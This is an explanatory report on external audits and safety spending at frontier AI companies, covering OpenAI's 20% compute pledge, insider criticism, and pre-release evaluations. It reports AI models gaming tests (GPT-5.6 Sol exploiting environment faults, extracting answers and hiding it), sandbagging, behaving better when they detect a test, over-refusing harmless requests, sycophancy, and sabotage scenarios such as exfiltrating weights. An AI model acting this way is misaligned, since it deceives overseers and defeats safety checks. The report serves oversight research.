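# External audits and safety spending at frontier AI companies after criticism from insiders

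## What counts as an external audit and as safety spending

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, current and former employees have publicly accused these companies of neglecting safety. The companies have responded by promising external audits and more safety spending. In an external audit, outsiders check a developer's models, claims or practices. Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power devoted to making models safe. It is hard to tell how far insider criticism led to these promises, because accidents, politics, new laws and commercial interest also encouraged them during the same years.

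Outside evaluators, people or bodies whom the developer does not employ, carry out the audits. Eight names recur:

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments.
- Apollo Research looks for models that appear to share their developers' aims but do not, the focus it described in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023).
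- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry body.
- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them.
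- Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models, often before release.

Newspapers use "audit" for nearly all of this work, but not all of these organisations accept the title of auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had never intended to claim to have audited anything. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for work that checks whether a company's safety and security claims are true and also judges its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing in that sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. The developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), asks for less. It presents third-party assessments as a way to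 build confidence in safety claims "where appropriate".

### Why the public product is not enough

Most evaluators get only the access to a chatbot that anyone can buy. But the public product is only one of a developer's many systems, which also include earlier checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer has. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable finding about the flagship product can be correct and still mislead people about the company. The same model also behaves differently once the developer connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. And a company may protect its product well but protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, poorly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards.

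AI models can be dangerous before release because developers often use them inside the company long before then, a practice known as internal deployment. Apollo Research has warned that these systems may work under weaker safety constraints and with permission to change code and run commands. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that an AI agent in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company's computers, and that a test shortly before release would not catch this. Both arguments describe what could happen rather than how often it does, but they show that a clean result on the public model leaves much of the risk unexamined.

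An audit can also examine whether a developer follows its own procedures. A developer may have a sound rule for holding back a dangerous model and break it under deadline pressure. Only someone who can read the decision records or talk to the staff involved would find out.

### Four activities that go by the name of audit

Most outside work consists of testing a model by giving it questions or staged scenarios and analysing its responses. Some tests measure capability in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad conduct such as lying. The results usually appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. They may not reveal much about how the model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. The OpenAI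 researcher Dan Selsam has written that models now notice so much about their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe them without the models realising it. Mallen still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Results also go out of date. AISI lists new tools, further training and the ability to handle longer texts among the changes after release that call for fresh testing.

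An evaluator can instead review a company's written claims, usually in a risk report, which is a developer's own assessment of the dangers its models pose. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR has reviewed several Anthropic reports since October 2025, including reports on whether a model might commit sabotage. Such a review can expose a weak argument that no test of the model would reveal. But the reviewer starts from the company's account, and even a careful one may never learn that the report omits an experiment or a model, or that staff routinely bypass a safeguard it describes.

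An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach involves reading transcripts of what the AI system did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The evidence is more persuasive than a staged scenario because it concerns real conduct. However, an investigation can explain in detail a single failure that somebody happened to notice without showing how many similar ones went unnoticed.

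In the newest arrangement, an embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. The fullest version is employee-like access, which is close to what the developer's own risk staff have and includes the training process, which outsiders have rarely seen. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint will be insufficient to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It says evaluators should therefore also examine intermediate checkpoints, the reward signals used in training, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. Embedding does not guarantee this access, because the company may restrict the evaluator to certain models and dates or decide which employees the evaluator meets.

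### Five questions to ask of an audit

Because the label settles so little, the value of an audit depends on its terms. Five questions bring them out.

1. What could the evaluator see? Access runs from "black-box", where the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, to "white-box", where the weights and inner workings are open to inspection. Time matters as well. SecureBio disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions for evaluators, puts the time often necessary at 20 or more, NPR reported.

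2. Who chose the evaluator, and who paid? Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall the energy company Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from it and looked away from signs of fraud. Refusing fees removes only part of the problem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models, and has itself disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

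3. What could the evaluator publish? Contracts often give the developer a redaction right, the power to remove information from the published report. One contract that Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Some agreements also require an attestation, a formal statement in which the developer confirms something its staff told the evaluator, before the evaluator may print it.

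4. Against what standard did the evaluator judge? The yardstick may be a law, industry practice or the company's own safety policy. A developer with an undemanding policy can pass an audit against it easily. AEF-1 does not fill this gap, since it deals with the conditions of an evaluation and with conflicts of interest, and leaves open how safe a model has to be.

5. Did anything have to change as a result? Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers fixed before release, Brundage and colleagues note. That is a real benefit, but the companies took part voluntarily. An audit has more force where a bad finding obliges the developer to delay a release or repair a safeguard.

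### AVERI's assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* also offers a scale for comparing audits. The paper accompanied the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He founded it on the principle that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Employees of leading AI companies have donated to it, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, so the scheme is partly a product of unease inside the industry. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the practical obstacles well and whose organisations would gain work if auditing spread.

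The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The examples below paraphrase those in the paper.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
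| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of one system, plus some internal information | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; a partial view inside key systems, safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the approval procedure for this release | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
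| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine any decision | Records of computing use show no hidden training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools; tampering with chips before delivery |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | Checks on the hardware confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

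The important step is from AAL-1, where the auditor largely accepts the company's statements, to AAL-2, where the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered directly. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some other industries would not call it an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, AAL-3 was at least very difficult to achieve and AAL-4, the highest level, was infeasible.

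Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are \$300,000 to \$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, \$1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. The greater burden on a developer is probably the staff time and sharing confidential information with outsiders.

### Why safety spending is hard to count

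An audit produces a report, but safety spending is often given only as a total, and developers differ on what they count toward it. Brundage and colleagues say an audit should cover the risk of an AI agent permanently deleting a customer's files by mistake, yet any company would want to fix that simply to keep the customer. They also include information security, which protects the public from a stolen model stripped of its safeguards but also protects the company's most valuable trade secret, the model weights. A narrow count of safety spending would leave out both kinds of work, while a broad one could include a good share of ordinary engineering.

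Headcounts also depend on what counts as safety work. Tom's Guide repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 of them specifically on safety. The smaller figure may exclude security engineers and people who make products more reliable. Anthropic and Accenture have pledged to invest at least \$1 billion each in AI safety over five years, but the pledge is hard to interpret without knowing what either company will count as AI safety.

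Computing power may be a better measure than money. Safety researchers need it to train experimental models, run large numbers of tests and monitor AI agents at work, and they draw on the same supply of chips that the company uses to train its next model and serve paying customers. A well-paid team with a small allocation can do little of this work. Some computing power also never appears in a cash budget, such as the free model use that companies give METR. In its best-known safety pledge, made in 2023, OpenAI promised a share of its computing power. Checking such a pledge means tracing what the chips were used for, which is technically difficult. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower assurance levels will have to trust the company's figures.

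## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety, 2023–2024

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to safety. Ten months later, it closed the team at the centre of the pledge. The episode is a poor guide to what OpenAI spends on safety today, but it is the clearest early case of insiders accusing a frontier developer of breaking a specific, numerical safety promise.

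### The wording of the pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new "Superalignment" team to find ways of making superintelligent AI, meaning systems much smarter than humans, follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team and gave themselves four years. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as able as a human one and run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the work depended on access to chips.

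OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the opening lines, OpenAI promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. It later promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for the problem of aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so later purchases would not increase the amount. But the South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future supply.

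The difference is large if computing power grows quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and tripled its total every year after that. The pledge would be 20 units, or 5 a year if the company spread it evenly over four years.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total | Pledged amount | Pledged share |
|---|---|---|---|
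| First | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

If the pledge had covered a fifth of OpenAI's computing power over all four years, it would have come to 800 units, forty times as much. The result also depends on what "secured" means. If it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the starting figure might be 300 units instead of 100, and the pledge would come to 60 units, or 1.5% of the four-year total.

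### What the team received

Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

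One source said that nobody had set a clear measure for the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. This weakens the claim that OpenAI had already broken its promise. Only ten of the 48 months had passed, and on an even schedule the team would have been due about a quarter of the total in its first year. The refusals are harder to explain, because a company intending to meet the pledge had little reason to keep rejecting requests from a team so far below the promised level.

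Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced Altman's return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The team still published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but more ambitious projects stalled.

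All of this comes from anonymous interviews, and Kahn cites no internal records of computing use. The sources said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike supported the main point under his own name.

### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts on X. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" until he "reached a breaking point". He said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling for compute. He gave no figures and did not directly accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging those who stayed to change the company's culture.

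Besides Sutskever and Leike, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who had left various teams in recent months, including Daniel Kokotajlo. A post that Fortune (2024) reproduced listed Kokotajlo and another researcher, William Saunders, alongside Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as smart as any person.

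OpenAI then disbanded the Superalignment team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and called for rigorous testing of models under development. They put less weight on theoretical work on future systems, which had been much of the team's purpose.

Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the company's case for placing safety researchers in its wider research arm, but conceded that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work beside the people building a model may well have more influence on it. The reorganisation also made the pledge harder to track, because there was no longer a single team whose share of computing power could be compared with the promised 20%.

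### The dispute over non-disparagement agreements

In the same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed why so few former employees had spoken openly. According to her description, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

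Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post, compares that statement with Piper's follow-up reporting for Vox. She had obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. His signature makes it harder to believe that he did not know about the provision, though it does not prove that he had read the terms.

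On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its departure papers. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and to release former staff from existing obligations, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering "a majority" of past employees.

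Outsiders could not tell which former OpenAI employees were still bound by non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to find out, borrowed from internet companies that posted notices saying they had never received a secret government demand for data. If a company later received one, it could legally remove its notice, and readers would infer why. The post noted that few former OpenAI employees had publicly confirmed their release.

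### The four demands of "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks they worried about. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

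1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
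4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel before going public, once an adequate one existed. They were concerned with whether people who knew of a problem could report it, and did not ask for computing power or external audits of models. The ability to report problems would also affect audits, since an evaluator learns little from employees who are afraid to talk.

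### What OpenAI did in response

OpenAI had already set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May and given it 90 days to review the company's safety processes. Four directors, including Altman, led the committee, and its members also included several of the company's technical and policy staff. After the review, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, without Altman and chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It gained the power to delay a model's release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. The committee also recommended stronger security, more openness about safety work, more collaboration with outside organisations and a single safety framework across the company.

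Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman twelve questions in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July. They asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. They also asked whether independent experts could test its systems before release and whether government agencies would get early access to its next model. Another question concerned tender offers, in which staff at a private company can sell their shares. If the company excludes an employee from these sales, the employee may be unable to turn valuable shares into money.

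Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that OpenAI would uphold the 20% promise and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except for mutual ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that employees had ways to raise safety concerns. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next model.

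In his letter, Kwon also gave a new account of the pledge, writing that it had always covered safety efforts across the company and had never belonged to one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said then that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also said that the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, and that this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counted product safety as well, it could meet the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

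The steps differed in how firmly they tied the company and in what outsiders could verify.

| Step | Did it bind OpenAI? | What could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of former staff, May 2024 | Probably, towards each person who received the notice | Only what recipients chose to confirm |
| New exit papers, May 2024 | No; OpenAI could rewrite them | Copies that departing staff shared |
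| Safety and Security Committee, May and September 2024 | Internally; the board could change its powers | Its members and published recommendations, but not its deliberations |
| Renewed 20% pledge, July 2024 | It set no terms that anyone could enforce | Nothing, without an account of computing use |
| Early access for the US AI Safety Institute, July 2024 | Not yet; talks were continuing | Whether an agreement followed |

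Several requests went without a clear answer. Kwon did not give the senators a percentage for current safety research. On tender offers, he only repeated that OpenAI would not cancel vested equity and did not say whether a critic could sell it. There is no sign that OpenAI accepted the signatories' demand to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort. Its general assurance about ways to raise concerns did not include a verifiably anonymous way to reach an independent body.

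Senator Charles Grassley separately questioned OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements after whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they were illegally restrictive. In his letter of 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The revised agreements would have let him check OpenAI's assurances directly. No public reply from the company is known.

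### The pledge and the safety staff after 2024

A former researcher estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

In 2026, Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the Superalignment team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would be well below the 5% a year needed to meet the pledge in even steps, although it would fit a schedule that left most of the pledge to the end. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute the estimate. Altman told the New Yorker only that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

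The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still meet it as written. Its computing supply has grown so much that a fifth of the 2023 amount would now be a small expense. The more recent 20% figure reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, is unrelated to the pledge. It refers to the extra computing power used to monitor AI systems, which is separate from alignment research.

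Nine of the eleven directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now also sit on the board of the for-profit company it controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from 2026. The two who do not are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that required the appointment of one such director within a year.

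### What prompted each step

OpenAI made the original pledge before the public criticism, so the criticism cannot explain it. The people who wanted the research wrote the announcement themselves, and Sutskever had the seniority to get it approved. The later shortage of chips suggests that the promise depended heavily on his position.

OpenAI's release of former employees from non-disparagement agreements is the strongest case of criticism producing a change. It came within about a week of Vox's first report, while staff were raising the same concerns inside the company, and OpenAI apologised for not acting sooner. It came twelve days before "Right to Warn", so the letter cannot have caused it. Former employees had leverage because they could supply documents that contradicted the company's account.

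The evidence on the Safety and Security Committee is weaker. OpenAI created the committee eleven days after Leike's posts, but announced at the same time that it had begun training its next flagship model, which was a separate reason for a safety review. The resignations probably affected the timing. They may also have affected the decision to remove Altman from the committee in September, though the senators had by then asked about independent experts in its governance.

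Kwon renewed the pledge, without giving any figures, in direct response to the senators, whose questions cited press reports based largely on insiders' accounts. The insiders' criticism therefore reached OpenAI through journalists and then Congress. The talks with the US AI Safety Institute had begun before Altman mentioned them, so the senators' letter may only have led him to make them public.

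OpenAI's agreement with California legally required it to appoint somebody by a deadline, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment a public-relations move during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, when insiders were again criticising the company. The uproar may explain the early timing, but OpenAI would have had to appoint somebody anyway.

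## Outside tests before release and outside reviews of risk reports

From March 2023 to autumn 2026, external audits were usually either tests of a model shortly before its release or reviews of a developer's risk report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists external audits starting with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Outsiders had been testing OpenAI's models for more than a year when Sam Altman wrote in July 2024 that the company was discussing early access for government testers.

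### How a pre-release test works

The developer normally gives the evaluator access through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send prompts and collect answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Some evaluators get less than a week of access before release, and others get more than 20 working days. Extra time lets them design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and repeat doubtful results. It also puts a greater burden on the developer when it wants to launch.

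A thorough test needs at least two versions of the model. The version closest to release, with its safeguards on, shows what a customer could get from it. A version without safety filters or safety training shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. SecureBio asks for both, and if it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio also guards against developers training a model on its questions. It keeps one set of questions private and compares the model's scores on that set with its scores on the others. If the model does much better on the others, it might have seen them in training. Developers receive only summary figures, so they cannot target particular questions. They see SecureBio's report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have no right to remove an unfavourable finding. Where it can,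 SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the system card, so that readers don't have to rely on what the company chooses to include. Unlike METR, it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, and it discloses when they do.

Coverage of the industry is uneven. METR's list has 15 entries, 12 of which cover OpenAI or Anthropic models that METR tested with the developer. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. The list includes no models from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access.

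Government institutes can provide help that private evaluators often cannot. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts that outside help is particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise. The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release, and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the following year. Britain's AISI has set out a schedule under which it would test a model whenever the model passed the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training, and again when outside developers released tools that made existing models more capable.

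### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried evaluating each other's models. A rival has technical skill that many outsiders lack and little reason to be lenient. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day.

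Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on the market, so the tests could not have delayed a release. The companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models to study the models themselves. The results therefore do not show how ChatGPT would have behaved with its own instructions and filters in place.

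An AI agent built on Claude played users and employers in invented situations, often over dozens of turns. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations. Anthropic measured cooperation with misuse by averaging the scores from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones.

Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, including requests for advice on terrorist attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged compliance. In most of those cases a direct request was enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Models sometimes ended up encouraging what appeared to be a user's delusions, most often GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. But o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests,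 doing so in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These scores are a weak basis for ranking the companies. Claude wrote the scenarios and marked the answers, including those of other Claude models, although it rarely knew which model it was marking. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it had far more experience with its own models. Bowman and colleagues therefore put little weight on precise comparisons. They say the exercise helped Anthropic learn about its models' limitations and improve its tests, but do not name a change to a particular model.

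### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a headline result can depend on a scoring rule. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model would complete half the time. To do this, it gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day and records how consistently the model finishes each one, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models generally do worse as tasks get longer.

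The difficulty was cheating, and METR (2026) detected more of it from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In some runs, the model used faults in the test environment to find out about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
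|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the figures are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours, perhaps longer than any task in the test.

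No way of counting these attempts is obviously correct. A model that cheats might have been able to do the job properly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all of METR's data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different figures.

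METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own experiment provided little evidence for it.

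OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, which METR calls "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI answered key questions about the model and told METR about incidents from OpenAI's internal use of it. METR did not disclose how long it had for the test.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

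METR was somewhat reassured by how GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. The model cheated and tried to hide its misconduct, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI caught incidents of this kind and passed them on. A company that notices crude misconduct would probably notice something worse. This reassurance could disappear if the next model misbehaved much less, because that model might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test can't settle which is true, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

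### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In an early example from 2025, Claude 3.7 concluded in its written reasoning that it was being tested and decided not to misbehave.

Some of the clearest evidence that the problem is growing comes from *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research (2025). It gives a rate of test awareness of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for results that score well. Because the figures come from different models, some of them experimental, they are weak evidence of how fast awareness is rising in products on sale. Hobbhahn also reports a more troubling result. When researchers suppressed a model's awareness of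 being tested, it did more covert harm, and when they increased its awareness, it did less. A model that recognises a test may therefore behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as conduct. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and models that pretend to be more cooperative than they are. Both behaviors make a model look less dangerous. According to the same overview, research by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic has shown that frontier models can already tell tests from real use very reliably.

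Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need much deeper access, including white-box access, because a deceptive model that recognised the test could appear harmless to anyone who only read its answers. Apollo also objects to testing only the final checkpoint, because warning signs that appeared during training may be gone by then.

Outsiders may also have to take a developer's word for what happened in training, because the developer may be unwilling to publish what it knows. Apollo Research proposes that an independent evaluator inspect the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion. It admits that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider could, but argues that spotting scheming takes a different kind of expertise, which one outside body could build up by working with several developers. An arrangement with a single company would therefore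 not be enough.

The companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum, makes a more modest case for outside tests, saying they can complement a developer's own safety work but cannot replace it. It argues that a company's staff know the system best, while outsiders bring fresh methods and specialist knowledge and can confirm important claims. It considers outside tests most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or relies on an untried safeguard. Developers also fear that giving outsiders wider access would expose design secrets to competitors.

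These positions are partly compatible. Pre-release tests are still useful despite evaluation awareness. If a model helps a tester design a weapon, it has that ability whether or not it detects the test. A reassuring result is harder to interpret, and developers usually cite tests to provide reassurance.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

METR's first review covered a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in summer 2025 on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic defined sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

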